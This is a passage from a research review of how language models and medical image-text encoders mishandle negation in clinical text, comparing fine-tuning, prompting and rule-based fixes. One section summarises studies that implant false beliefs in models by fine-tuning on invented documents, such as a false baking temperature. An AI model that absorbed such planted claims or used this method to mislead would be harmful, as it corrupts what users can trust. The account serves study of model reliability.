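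The studies also used different kinds of models. Zhou and colleagues studied base models, while Yoon and colleagues studied models trained to follow instructions and got most of their detailed results from Gemma 3 12B. Both studies included Llama 3.1 8B, but one used its base form and the other its instruction-trained form. Running both sets of prompts through both forms of Llama would show how much of the disagreement comes from the prompts and how much from the training. Disabling late attention on the capital-city questions would also test whether shortcut heads matter there.

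Research on people doesn't settle whether suppression or construction is more natural. In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues, 2024), 78 volunteers moved a mouse along a scale to show what phrases such as "not good" meant. They first moved toward "good", turned toward "bad" about 0.7 seconds after the adjective appeared, and stopped short of where they put "bad" itself. Brain recordings from a separate experiment also suggested that "not" weakens a meaning without reversing it. Zhou and colleagues cite this study in support of construction, but Zuanazzi and colleagues describe the process as suppression. The adjectives they tested also lie on a scale, with a middle ground that "frog" and "Madrid" lack.

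### A prediction for clinical text

Neither team used clinical text, but their results suggest that the strongest clinical associations should be the hardest to negate. If "denies" produces a shift of similar size in every note, a model should make more errors when the rest of the note points strongly to the denied finding. It would be more likely to miss "denies chest pain" in the note of a patient with a heart attack than in that of a patient with a sprained ankle. Kim and colleagues' earlier finding that models repeated well-known answers more often than obscure ones fits this pattern.

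The closest clinical study is *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026). It removed findings from case descriptions and measured, in five small open models, how far each diagnosis led its nearest rival in log-probability. Medical reviewers examined 130 of the strongest effects and judged 11 invalid. All 11 were among the 20 that a program had flagged because a finding described as absent raised support for a diagnosis. In some of them, "no recent travel" made a model favor an asthma attack or Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder.

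The misuse of absent findings made up only 1% to 3% of the total effect in each model. The study also compared cases with and without a denial and never replaced "no chest pain" with "chest pain", so it can't show whether a denial affects a model enough.

A direct test would use three versions of each note: the patient reports a finding, denies it, or doesn't mention it. The model would complete the sentence "In this note, chest pain is", and the researcher would record the logits of "present" and "absent". The version with no mention shows how strongly the rest of the note suggests chest pain, and comparing it with the denial shows how much "denies" changes the logits. If the prediction is right, the denial should nearly always shift the logits toward "absent", but "present" should still score higher more often in notes where it had a larger lead without the denial.

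Researchers could choose weak and strong associations in advance by counting how often a finding and a disease appear near each other in a model's training text. *Counting Clues* counted these pairings for OLMo, whose training text is public. Choosing diagnoses from the counts alone gave 46.7% accuracy on 719 exam questions, close to the model's own 44.1%. But the counts and the model were right on the same questions only slightly more often than expected by chance, so the counts are a rough guide and the logits remain the better measure.

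The prediction could fail in medicine because doctors deliberately record the absence of findings they would otherwise expect. "Denies chest pain" may therefore be especially common in notes about suspected heart attacks, and a model trained on many such notes might process these denials more easily than "not the capital of Spain".

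## Whether further training fixes the errors

Training has fixed some narrow errors. Fine-tuned models labeled absent findings in the i2b2 notes better than a prompted GPT-4o did, and ALiT made a model change its answers to negated questions far more often. But a model trained on negated sentences may instead learn the claim that a sentence denies, or learn to treat "not" as a sign that a sentence is wrong.

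### Learning a claim from its denial

*Negation Neglect* (Mayne and colleagues, May 2026) found that models fine-tuned on documents that marked a claim as false came to treat the claim as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) had studied the simpler case of documents that present a false claim as true. This training often had the same effect, but the effect was less robust when the claim contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

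In most experiments, Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents of about 500 tokens each. One set contained the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Belief in such claims usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. The team then told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, but this lowered belief only slightly.

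Repeating the claim clearly and consistently greatly increased the model's belief in it. Whether the documents attributed the claim to famous institutions, invented ones or none made no difference. This suggests why a disclaimer might fail. The model learns by predicting each next word, so a document with one warning and several hundred words about the claim mostly trains it to produce the claim. The documents in these experiments supported the claim throughout, so the results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

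A hospital might fine-tune a model on sentences such as "drug X does not treat disease Y" to stop it from recommending X. If the same effect occurred, the training would strengthen the link it was meant to break. This is an inference, because no published study appears to have tested it on medical text. It may hold there because plausible claims were the easiest to implant, and mistaken medical beliefs are often plausible. But the effect may be weaker for short denials, which put "not" right next to the claim, whereas a disclaimer can be a page away. And in Zhang and colleagues' small GPT-2 experiment, larger models handled negation better when their training text contained more of it.

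A clinical check of the retrained model would need to include treatment decisions as well as direct questions about whether X treats Y. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false answers about capital cities, then tested them with direct questions and with a card game that depended on the same facts. The models gave the false answer to 96% to 100% of the direct questions, but made false choices in the game only 2 to 14 percentage points more often than models trained on true answers. Choices in the game also shifted toward the false answer for facts that had passed the direct test.

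### Treating "not" as a sign of falsehood

A model can score well on negated sentences by calling all of them false. García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023), in *This is not a Dataset*, built about 381,000 true and false sentences from a dictionary database. "Bills are never part of birds" is false, while "Bills are never part of human bodies" is true. The instruction-trained model Flan-T5 labeled nearly every negated sentence false, so it was right on 96% of those like the first but only 6% of those like the second.

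Fine-tuning on these sentences raised the models' scores, but they still relied on superficial cues and generalized poorly. The models are old, but the risk applies to any training set in which negated statements tend to be false. A set of clinical statements made by inserting "no" into true ones would have this flaw, because every negated statement in it would be false.

### Four kinds of statement about a patient

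Qu and Färber (2025), in *MediEval*, trained models on statements about real patients. They generated the statements using medical vocabularies and discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a large public database of hospital records. Each statement was either true or false in general, and either supported or unsupported by the patient's record. The examples below are for a patient who takes omeprazole for acid reflux and whose record also mentions atenolol, a blood pressure drug.

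| | Supported by the record | Not supported by the record |
|---|---|---|
| Medically true | Omeprazole treats reflux | Aluminum hydroxide treats reflux |
| Medically false | Atenolol treats reflux | Insulin treats reflux |

In the bottom row, "supported" means only that atenolol and reflux both appear in the record. The false statement that atenolol treats reflux therefore looks familiar, even though the record doesn't contain it.

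The truth inversion rate is the share of these false but supported statements that a model labels true and supported. Despite its name, the measure doesn't require a negation or a pair of opposites. A model that labels "atenolol treats reflux" as true may not have learned what atenolol is for. Only 3% of the samples involve a contraindication. A low rate is therefore good for patients but is little evidence of whether a model can interpret "denies" or distinguish hypo- from hyper-.

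A model can also get a low rate without being accurate. GPT-5 and GPT-4o, which received no training on the task, both had rates of zero, but neither correctly identified any false statements. Qu and Färber attribute the zeros to the models never choosing the label "false but supported". This explanation is incomplete, because the models could still have called those statements true and supported. Some of the GPT scores also conflict. GPT-4o's average recall of 50% is possible only if it labeled every true statement correctly, yet it reportedly called 47% of the unsupported true statements supported.

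### How CoRFu penalizes a wrong preference

Qu and Färber's training method, Counterfactual Risk-Aware Fine-tuning (CoRFu), extends direct preference optimization. Each training example pairs a true and supported statement with one from another group, and the model learns to prefer the first. The method tracks a margin,

S = β × (change in log-probability of the preferred statement − change in log-probability of the other),

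where both changes are measured from a reference copy of the model and β is a fixed scaling factor. The loss for each pair is

−log(1 / (1 + e^−S)), plus λS² if S is below zero.

The first part is the ordinary method. The second is the asymmetric penalty, which grows quickly as the margin becomes more negative. With λ = 0.5, a margin of 3 gives a loss of 0.05, while a margin of −3 gives a loss of 3.05 under the ordinary method and 7.55 with the penalty.

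The formula penalizes the model when it has moved toward the wrong statement since the reference copy, although the paper describes the penalty as applying when the model ranks the wrong statement higher. A model that still prefers the wrong statement, but less strongly than before, therefore receives no penalty. The formula also treats all wrong preferences alike, so the choice of pairs determines which errors the training targets.

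The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. F1 scores are out of 100, and the overall score averages the four groups.

| Training | Overall F1 | F1, true and supported | F1, false but supported | Truth inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 61.5 | 83.6 | 38.2 | 21.1% |
| Ordinary preference training, against true but unsupported | 59.5 | 53.5 | 56.7 | 27.9% |
| CoRFu, against true but unsupported | 77.9 | 73.2 | 78.9 | 0.0% |
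| CoRFu, against false but supported | 72.9 | 84.2 | 71.1 | 11.5% |
| CoRFu, against false and unsupported | 69.0 | 70.6 | 70.0 | 17.7% |
| CoRFu, all three mixed | 69.6 | 67.7 | 72.1 | 12.9% |
| CoRFu, all three in stages | 70.6 | 70.6 | 72.3 | 3.5% |

The paper's abstract says that CoRFu eliminates truth inversion. That is true of only one variant, and elsewhere the paper describes the errors as reduced. The abstract also gives a gain of 16.4 points over "the base model", but the comparison is with a model that had already been fine-tuned on the four labels. (The four group scores of the best variant average 77.2, not 77.9, which would make the gain 15.7.)

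It is hard to explain why the best variant reached zero truth inversion without training on pairs that contained false statements, while the variant trained directly against false but supported statements still made the error 11.5% of the time. The best variant also cut truth inversion in Qwen3 8B from 31.1% to zero and raised its overall score from 59.9 to 71.0. The other four variants reduced truth inversion in Qwen too, but their overall scores were lower than after supervised fine-tuning.

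The zeros may also come from a small number of statements. The test set should contain about 930 false but supported statements. But eight of the 13 supervised models have truth inversion rates that match fractions of 19, and both 4/19 (21.1%) and 5/19 (26.3%) appear three times, which would be a strange coincidence with 930 statements. The other rates don't fit the pattern, so the actual number of statements is unclear. If it was 19, a model that made the error 10% of the time would still have a 14% chance of making none.

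The best variant also got worse at recognizing true, supported statements, with its F1 falling from 83.6 to 73.2. For a tool that checks summaries, this could mean more false alarms about correct entries, more wrong entries accepted, or both. The variant trained against false but supported statements avoided this loss, so a hospital might reasonably prefer it despite its lower overall score.

### Teaching image-text encoders from photographs

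Most other attempts to reduce negation errors in medicine through training involve encoders modeled on CLIP, which turns images and captions into embeddings. Training moves each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. The encoder then matches an X-ray to the caption whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. Ordinary captions rarely mention what is missing from a picture, so CLIP's training data contains few examples of "no".

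*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, a set of tests on photographs, videos and chest X-rays. In one medical task, models chose whether an X-ray showed lung opacity, a hazy area on the film, or atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. In another, they chose between "shows Lung Opacity" and "does not show Lung Opacity". Accuracy was 15.8% lower on the second task for BioMedCLIP and 33.2% lower for CONCH. The larger drop is weaker evidence because CONCH is a model for microscope slides.

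The team then fine-tuned CLIP on tens of millions of captions that a language model had rewritten to mention missing objects. They also fine-tuned it on the original captions to separate the effect of negation from that of extra training. The table's retrieval scores are the share of searches that returned the right photograph in the first five results.

| Further training of CLIP | Ordinary searches | Searches with a negation | Choosing one of four captions |
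|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Original captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| Negated captions | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| Negated captions and multiple-choice sets | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

Alhamoud and colleagues report in their abstract a 10% increase in recall on negated searches after fine-tuning. Training on the original captions alone produced about two thirds of that gain, so the negated captions added only about 3 points. The negated captions helped much more when CLIP had to choose a caption, a task on which training on the original captions made it worse. The gains carried over from the training images to a separate set of photographs and to videos, but they didn't test the fine-tuned models on the X-ray tasks.

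An earlier fix, ConCLIP, generalized badly. It was trained on captions that followed a fixed template and scored 99.7% on held-out examples of the same kind, but it did no better than the original CLIP on NegBench's caption-choice task. It had learned to detect negation but gave "no dog" and "no cat" nearly the same embedding.

### One finding and 230 X-rays

Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025) adapted ConCLIP's method to chest X-rays in *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*. They started from CheXagent, a model already trained on X-rays, and worked with a single finding, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Each training example for their second and better model, CON2 CLIP, had an X-ray and its description, plus an X-ray showing the opposite and its description. Training moved each image toward its own description and away from the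 opposite one.

CON2 CLIP was nearly 15% more accurate than CheXagent at retrieving ten X-rays that matched a negated description. It did slightly worse on positive descriptions, but the article's text doesn't include the size of the difference.

The team trained on 230 images and tested on 70, all from one public collection. Half of the test images showed an effusion, so ten images chosen at random would include about five correct ones. If the gain is in percentage points, it means one or two more correct images per search. The 99 test prompts included both fixed and natural phrasing, and CON2 CLIP separated positive from negative in both. Vu and Sheshappanavar say the small dataset and single condition raise concerns about generalization.

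### Training some layers more than others

Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026), in *NAST*, used far more data. They built nearly a million image-caption pairs from chest X-ray reports, changing one detail at a time. A caption reporting a "small left pneumothorax" (air that has leaked around the lung) might be changed to report a large one or none. In other captions, they swapped left and right. They don't report results for each type of change, so it is unclear whether training helped with left and right in particular.

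A separate test used 6,965 pairs of questions that described healthy findings with and without a negation. For example, "no pneumonia" became "aerated alveoli", meaning air-filled lungs. All seven medical models tested did worse on the negated version, even though phrases such as "aerated alveoli" are less natural.

Negation-Aware Selective Training (NAST) first measures how much each layer contributes to processing negation. It gives CLIP a correct caption, replaces the activations at one layer with those from the opposite caption, and measures how much of the difference between the two captions' scores disappears. The first four layers had the largest effect. NAST then scales each layer's training updates according to its effect, so the layers most involved in negation change most.

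| Model | Right caption from a set of 5 to 7 | Right caption, no negations | Accuracy lost when a question uses negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 24.6% | 46.2% | 15.4 points |
| CLIP, standard fine-tuning | 38.9% | 55.1% | 9.8 points |
| CLIP trained by Alhamoud and colleagues | 48.7% | 58.9% | 6.3 points |
| NAST | 55.6% | 59.8% | 2.8 points |

NAST seems to beat standard fine-tuning by nearly 17 points in the first column, but standard fine-tuning didn't use the caption sets, which were a large part of NAST's training. In two fairer comparisons, weighting the layers added around 2 points. When Abbasi and colleagues retrained the NegBench model on the same X-ray caption sets, it scored 52.1%, compared with 54.3% for NAST. Making NAST's updates almost even across layers lowered its score from 55.6% to 53.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the training examples.

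NAST also improved on captions without negations, so it is the clearest case here of a model getting better at negation without getting worse at positive statements. The team says the gap between question types shrank because the model answered negated questions better, but doesn't give separate scores for the two types.

The third row suggests that training on ordinary photographs helps with X-rays. The evidence is not conclusive, because that model also improved by nearly 13 points on captions without negations, so much of its gain may not come from handling negation better. ConCLIP also beat CLIP by 20 points on these X-ray captions, though it did not beat CLIP on NegBench. According to the paper, some of the comparison models were fine-tuned "where applicable", but it doesn't specify which. A later comparison in the paper implies that the third row's model was not trained on X-rays, but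 the paper doesn't state this directly.

### Which gains carried over

Good results at a second hospital can still come from a shortcut. *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic* (Ko and Park, 2025) trained encoders on MIMIC chest X-rays and tested them on MIMIC and on Open-i, a separate collection. In one task, the encoder had to choose between the original report and a copy that wrongly denied a finding. In a second task, the copy left the finding out.

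| Training | MIMIC, finding denied | MIMIC, finding left out | Open-i, finding denied | Open-i, finding left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP method | 75.4% | 72.4% | 62.7% | 62.6% |
| With falsely negated reports added | 97.3% | 71.7% | 96.7% | 62.3% |
| Full method | 96.5% | 80.1% | 96.4% | 73.8% |

Adding falsely negated reports to the training data nearly solved the first test at both sites but didn't help with the second. On Open-i, the score on the first test rose from 62.7% to 96.7%, which would have looked like excellent generalization without the second test. Ko and Park suspect that the encoder had learned to spot the inserted sentences, which sounded unnatural.

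The full method also gives partial credit to reports with similar meanings and adds information about how findings relate to one another. It improved results on both tests at both sites, as well as disease classification, so at least some of the gain is probably real. On a harder test, where the encoder had to confirm one finding and rule out another in the same X-ray, it was right about both only 34.4% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

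Abbasi and colleagues also tested NAST on CheXpert, a collection from a different hospital than NAST's training images. Accuracy on X-rays labeled by experts rose from 58.3% to 63.7%. The gain was much smaller than on the team's own captions, but the test used plain sentences such as "There is no edema", so familiarity with the training captions was less likely to raise the score.

| Training | New wording | New hospital or image collection | Statements without negation |
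|---|---|---|---|
| CoRFu | Not tested | Not tested | Lower F1 on true, supported statements in the best variant |
| NegBench captions | Improved | Improved on photographs and videos | Better or worse, depending on the training mix |
| CON2 CLIP | Improved on varied phrasing, not clearly new | Not tested | Slightly worse |
| Ko and Park's full method | Improved when the finding was left out | Improved | Better disease classification |
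| NAST | Improved on plain sentences | Improved modestly | Better |

The best evidence that the gains transfer to a new hospital comes from image-text encoders. Among text models, ALiT's gains carried over to general datasets it hadn't trained on, while Ji and colleagues' fine-tuned assertion model did badly on sleep notes from a new center, though the sample was tiny. CoRFu's test patients were new to the model, but their records came from the same database as the training data, and the same generator produced the statements.

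None of the medical studies reports testing a model on a finding deliberately left out of its negation training. A researcher could remove every mention of pneumothorax from the training captions, then test whether the encoder can distinguish "no pneumothorax" from "pneumothorax". The result would suggest whether the encoder had learned a general rule for "no" that it can apply to new findings, or a separate rule for each finding.

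## Prompting and rule-based checks

Hospitals often can't retrain a commercial model, but they can change the prompt and check the answer. A prompt can warn the model about negation or have it list the findings before it reasons from them. A rule-based check can then flag answers that seem to reverse the clinical meaning. These remedies cost little, but some of the tests overstate how well they work.

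### Warning a model about negation

In *This is not a Disimprovement*, Barreto and Jana (2025) added short instructions to the question "Is the following statement True or False?" They used about 90,000 test sentences from García-Ferrero and colleagues' dictionary-based dataset. One instruction was to watch for negation and "distractors", meaning sentences that don't make sense. Another was to watch for words like "not", "no" and "never". Two others described the model as an expert in linguistics or in negation.

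| Model | No warning | Negation and distractors | Negation words | Linguistics expert | Negation expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.0 2B | 57.8% | 60.9% | 60.3% | 60.2% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66.9% | 68.6% | 66.3% | 64.4% | 64.7% |
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 53.6% | 53.0% | 50.0% | 51.9% | 50.7% |

The paper's headline gain of 3.17 percentage points came from Granite with the first warning. Three of the four prompts lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy, and all four lowered Qwen1.5's. Two older models, FLAN-T5 and GPT-2, scored about 50% with every prompt, which is no better than guessing.

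The other headline gain, 25.14 points, also comes from Granite and applies only to sentences in which a distractor replaces a key word, as when "A study may be a document" becomes "A use may be a document". That example contains no negative word, so the gain may have little to do with understanding "not". Granite's accuracy on these sentences rose from 7% to 32%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing. GPT-2 scored 86% on them without any warning, probably because it gave almost every sentence the same answer.

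Changing the order of the warning and the question affected accuracy about as much as adding the warning did. Qwen1.5 1.8B's accuracy fell by 2.4 points, and the 7B version's rose by 2.2. FLAN-T5's accuracy barely changed, which Barreto and Jana attribute to how the model represents word positions. But the accuracy of a model that is guessing can't fall much, so this result is weak evidence for their explanation.

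They also measured how much attention each model paid to the last negative word. Within a model family, models that paid more attention to it tended to be more accurate. But the warning that worked best for Granite and Qwen2.5 lowered their attention to the word, and the one that raised Qwen2.5's attention by a third slightly lowered its accuracy. This fits the earlier evidence that models often register a negation without acting on it.

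### Choosing between "edema" and "no edema"

In *CXR-ContraBench*, Fang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested several remedies on the same chest X-ray questions. In their main test, the model must choose which finding is present from three options, such as "Edema", "No edema" and "Atelectasis". The correct answer is always a finding that the X-ray shows, so choosing its negated form is a polarity error.

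The test has 235 questions drawn from CheXpert. MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, chose the negated option 153 times. MedGemma-27B chose it 105 times and GPT-4o 25 times. LLaVA-Med, another medical model, never chose it. MedGemma-4B performed similarly on a larger set of 135,754 questions, choosing the negated option 63% of the time.

MedGemma-4B chose "No consolidation" for every patient with consolidation but "No atelectasis" for only 11% of those with atelectasis, so it didn't simply prefer any option containing "no".

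As a control, the team removed the negated option and offered the correct finding alongside two findings that the X-ray didn't show. They could build this control for 210 of the questions.

| Model | Accuracy with a negated option | Accuracy in the control |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 30.0% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 30.0% | 46.2% |
| MedGemma-27B | 51.0% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4o | 62.4% | 45.7% |

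Removing the negated option helped three models, so that option probably caused many of their errors. Even without it, none of the four was right much more than 60% of the time, so they also had trouble reading the X-rays.

GPT-4o did worse in the control. Fang and colleagues suggest that it had been using the negated option to eliminate answers. The negated option may also have revealed the answer, because the correct finding was the only one that appeared twice.

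The published counts suggest a flaw in the main test. An exam apparently qualified only if it showed at least two findings, and the second seems to have served as the "wrong" option even though it was also present. The evidence comes from a set of questions about absent findings, which the team built from the same 200 X-ray exams and six findings. It has 507 questions from 132 exams, one for each absent finding, which leaves 132 × 6 − 507 = 285 present findings. The main test covers 235 present findings from 82 exams, so the other 50 exams had 50 present findings between them, or one each.

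If so, two of the three options were true. GPT-4o made 63 errors besides its 25 negated answers, and most of those 63 may have named a finding that was on the X-ray. The counts of negated answers are still valid, because "No edema" is false when edema is present. But the control changed the negated option and also replaced a true alternative with false ones.

### When "no edema" is a reasonable answer

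The second set of questions is about which finding is absent. If the patient has no edema, the answer key lists "Edema" as correct and "No edema" as a contradiction. The key is right if the question is read literally, because the absent finding is edema. But radiologists write "No edema" to report that edema is absent, and many people would give the same answer.

"No edema" describes this patient correctly, so it isn't a polarity error in the clinical sense. But if a program stored "No edema" in a database field for absent findings, it would create a double negative that another program might misread.

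The scores depend heavily on which view one takes. The last column below counts both wordings as correct.

| Model | Accuracy by the answer key | Accuracy if "No edema" also counts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2% | 94.9% |
| MedGemma-4B | 24.1% | 93.3% |
| LLaVA-Med | 67.1% | 75.3% |
| LLaVA-Med, chain-of-thought | 11.8% | 99.8% |

GPT-4o had the most contradictions of these models (470), but it nearly always recognized when a finding was absent. Chain-of-thought prompting raised LLaVA-Med's contradictions from 42 to 446, which the paper presents as evidence that such prompting can make the problem worse. The prompting made the model worse at giving the required wording, but its accuracy rose by 24 points under the more generous count.

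### Instructions, worked examples and fine-tuning

The chain-of-thought prompt had the model identify whether the question was about presence or absence, and which option was negated. It then stated the rule for answering, which for questions about presence was to avoid the negated option. MedGemma-4B still chose the negated option 122 times, down from 153. (Another table in the paper gives 110.) Qwen2.5-VL improved more, from 153 to 57.

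*Assessing Step-by-Step Reasoning against Lexical Negation*, an older text-only study by Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, also found step-by-step reasoning unreliable when a word such as "plausible" became "implausible".

A shorter instruction about presence and absence helped the larger models more. The team tested it only on questions about absent findings, so the results show how well models followed the required wording. GPT-4o's contradictions fell from 470 to 135 and MedGemma-27B's from 335 to 18, although about 12% of MedGemma-27B's replies were unreadable. MedGemma-4B's contradictions rose from 351 to 406. Shuffling the answer options, with no new instruction, lowered MedGemma-4B's count to 256, compared with 282 for chain-of-thought prompting on the same questions.

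Three worked examples from the Open-i collection made almost no difference on questions about present findings, where MedGemma-4B chose the negated option 160 times and Qwen2.5-VL 150 times. On questions about absent findings, the examples raised MedGemma-4B's contradictions to 486 but lowered Qwen2.5-VL's from 504 to 354.

LoRA fine-tuning on 4,000 questions in the same format gave both models perfect scores on both sets. Fang and colleagues warn that the models may have learned a trick, such as avoiding options that begin with "No". The apparent flaw in the main test makes this more likely. If an X-ray showed two of the listed findings, a model could tell which one was marked correct only from the wording or order of the options.

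### A rule that swaps the answer

The team's preferred remedy, QCCV-Neg, is a rule that runs after the model has answered. It checks four conditions:

1. Exactly one option contains a negation.
2. The model chose that option.
3. The question clearly asks which finding is present or which is absent.
4. Exactly one other option names the same finding without the negation.

If all four hold, the rule replaces "No edema" with "Edema". Otherwise it leaves the answer unchanged. It doesn't use the X-ray or query the model again.

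On the 235 questions about present findings, the rule raised MedGemma-4B's accuracy from 31.5% to 96.6% and Qwen2.5-VL's from 30.2% to 95.3%. GPT-4o improved only from 62.6% to 73.2%, because most of its errors didn't involve the negated option.

These gains come from the design of the test. In both CheXpert sets, the correct answer is always the positive option that matches the negated one. A program that chose the positive option for whichever finding was named twice would score 100% without a model or an image. On the questions about absent findings, the rule's accuracy equals what a model would get if "No edema" also counted as correct.

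Outside such a test, the rule could do harm. Suppose a model answers "No edema" for 100 patients, half of whom have edema, so 50 answers are right. If the rule changed every answer to "Edema", 50 would still be right, but the 50 patients without edema would now have a false diagnosis. The third condition offers some protection, because asking which finding is present assumes that at least one is. In practice, the person asking may not know whether any is present.

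The rule made little difference to more ordinary questions. In 30,000 questions sampled from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, it changed 51 of MedGemma-4B's answers. Of these, 28 went from wrong to right, one went from right to wrong, and 22 stayed wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 80.36% to 80.45%. The one new error was on a question about what was "least likely present", which the rule handled incorrectly.

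The rule also depends on a list of phrases, as NegEx did in 2001. When the team changed "No edema" to forms such as "No evidence of edema", MedGemma-4B chose the negated option 215 times out of 235, and the original rule corrected none of those answers. Adding the new phrases to the list fixed all of them, but a report could still use a phrase that isn't on the list.

### What a warning costs

A warning that helps a model catch more errors can also make it report errors that aren't there. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects with questions that rest on a false assumption about cancer. In one, a person says that their 70-year-old mother has advanced lymphoma and that her companions have said she will get no treatment, then asks what to expect. A good answer would explain that advanced lymphoma is treatable and sometimes curable, but a model that accepts the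 premise may describe only end-of-life care.

The test has 585 such questions, plus 150 in which physicians found no false assumption. The researchers produced a warning with GEPA, a method that automatically rewrites a prompt to improve its results. They also tried adding a monitoring agent to MDAgents, a system in which copies of a model play a team of doctors.

| Model | False assumptions corrected | Sound questions handled correctly |
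|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 88% |
| GPT-4o with warning | 68% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with warning | 88% | 68% |
| GPT-4o in MDAgents | 2% | 90% |
| GPT-4o in MDAgents with monitor | 81% | 35% |

In the conference abstract, Zhu and colleagues report that warnings can raise accuracy to 80% but lead to false alarms on 41% of the sound questions. These figures seem to come from different models. GPT-4o had a 41% false-alarm rate but corrected only 68% of the false assumptions. The article's text gives 80% for Gemini, but the table gives 88%.

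Whether a warning raises overall accuracy depends on how common false assumptions are. Let m be the share of questions that contain one. GPT-4o gains 56 points on those questions and loses 29 on the rest, so the change in its accuracy is

56m − 29(1 − m).

The warning improves GPT-4o's accuracy only when more than 34% of questions contain a false assumption. For Gemini, the threshold is 37%. If one question in ten contained a false assumption, the warning would lower GPT-4o's accuracy by about 20 points. The warning may still be worthwhile if missing a dangerous belief does much more harm than questioning a correct one.

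Both the gains and the losses are probably larger here than they would be with ordinary questions. *Cancer-Myth* (2026) kept false-assumption questions that had already fooled a model, and according to its project page, the sound questions were ones that models had wrongly flagged. But the warning also lowered scores on five other medical benchmarks. Gemini's accuracy on MedQA, the licensing-exam benchmark, fell from 92% to 85%.

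*Cancer-Myth* doesn't test negation, but a warning about contraindications could have the same drawback, so a test of such a warning would need to include safe drugs.

### Listing the findings before reasoning

A prompt can make negation explicit by having the model record each finding as present or absent before it reasons. Two diagnostic systems do something like this. *GraphDx* (2026) has the model label each observation present, absent or unknown. *Thinking Like a Clinician* (2026) asks for abnormal findings and "pertinent negatives", meaning normal results that help rule out a disease, such as a negative troponin test when a heart attack is suspected. No one appears to have published a test of whether such lists reduce polarity errors.

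The closest evidence concerns lists that sort facts by topic. *Structured clinical reasoning prompt enhances LLM's diagnostic capabilities* (Sonoda, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 322 quiz cases from a radiology journal. When the model first organized each case under headings such as symptoms, medications and laboratory results, it got 60.6% of the diagnoses right, compared with 56.5% with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. With the list, the model got 27 more cases right but missed 14 that it had diagnosed correctly with the ordinary prompt.

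The model needed the original text as well as its own summary. With only the summary, it scored 56.2%, so the summaries may have left out useful information.

In one case, the list seems to have helped the model use an absent finding. The patient had a rare inflammatory disorder called neuro-Sweet disease. With the ordinary prompt, Claude diagnosed neuro-Behçet's disease. After making the list, it ranked Behçet's second because the patient had no mouth or genital ulcers. Sonoda and colleagues didn't report how often this happened or count polarity errors.

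Recording absent findings separately from present ones had a small effect in *A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction* (2026), which presents a model that predicts which patients will return to the hospital. Merging the two into a single "mentioned" label lowered the share of readmissions the model caught from 66.7% to 61.0%. But its ability to rank patients by risk hardly changed (0.638 against 0.636, where guessing scores 0.5), so merging the labels may mainly have changed how many patients it flagged. This comparison did not test prompting.

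A negation probe on paired notes would test this better than MedQA, whose diagnosis questions contain few of the absent findings that *Counting Clues* looked for. The probe would compare three prompts: one asking for a list of findings with statuses, one asking for the list without statuses, and one asking for no list. The statuses should include "unknown" to discourage invented denials like those in Singh's diagnostic system.

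A list of findings with statuses would also give a rule something better to check than the format of a question. Software could compare each status with the label that a separate assertion model gives the same finding in the note. Suppose a list of 1,000 findings contains 10 reversals, and the checker mislabels 4% of findings, about the error rate of the fine-tuned models on the i2b2 notes. If the two models' errors were independent, the check would catch nearly all 10 reversals and raise about 40 false alarms. It would catch fewer if both models mislabeled findings in the same difficult sentences. With medspaCy as the checker, which mislabeled 23% of the terms in Su and colleagues' radiology reports, the check would raise nearly 230 false alarms.
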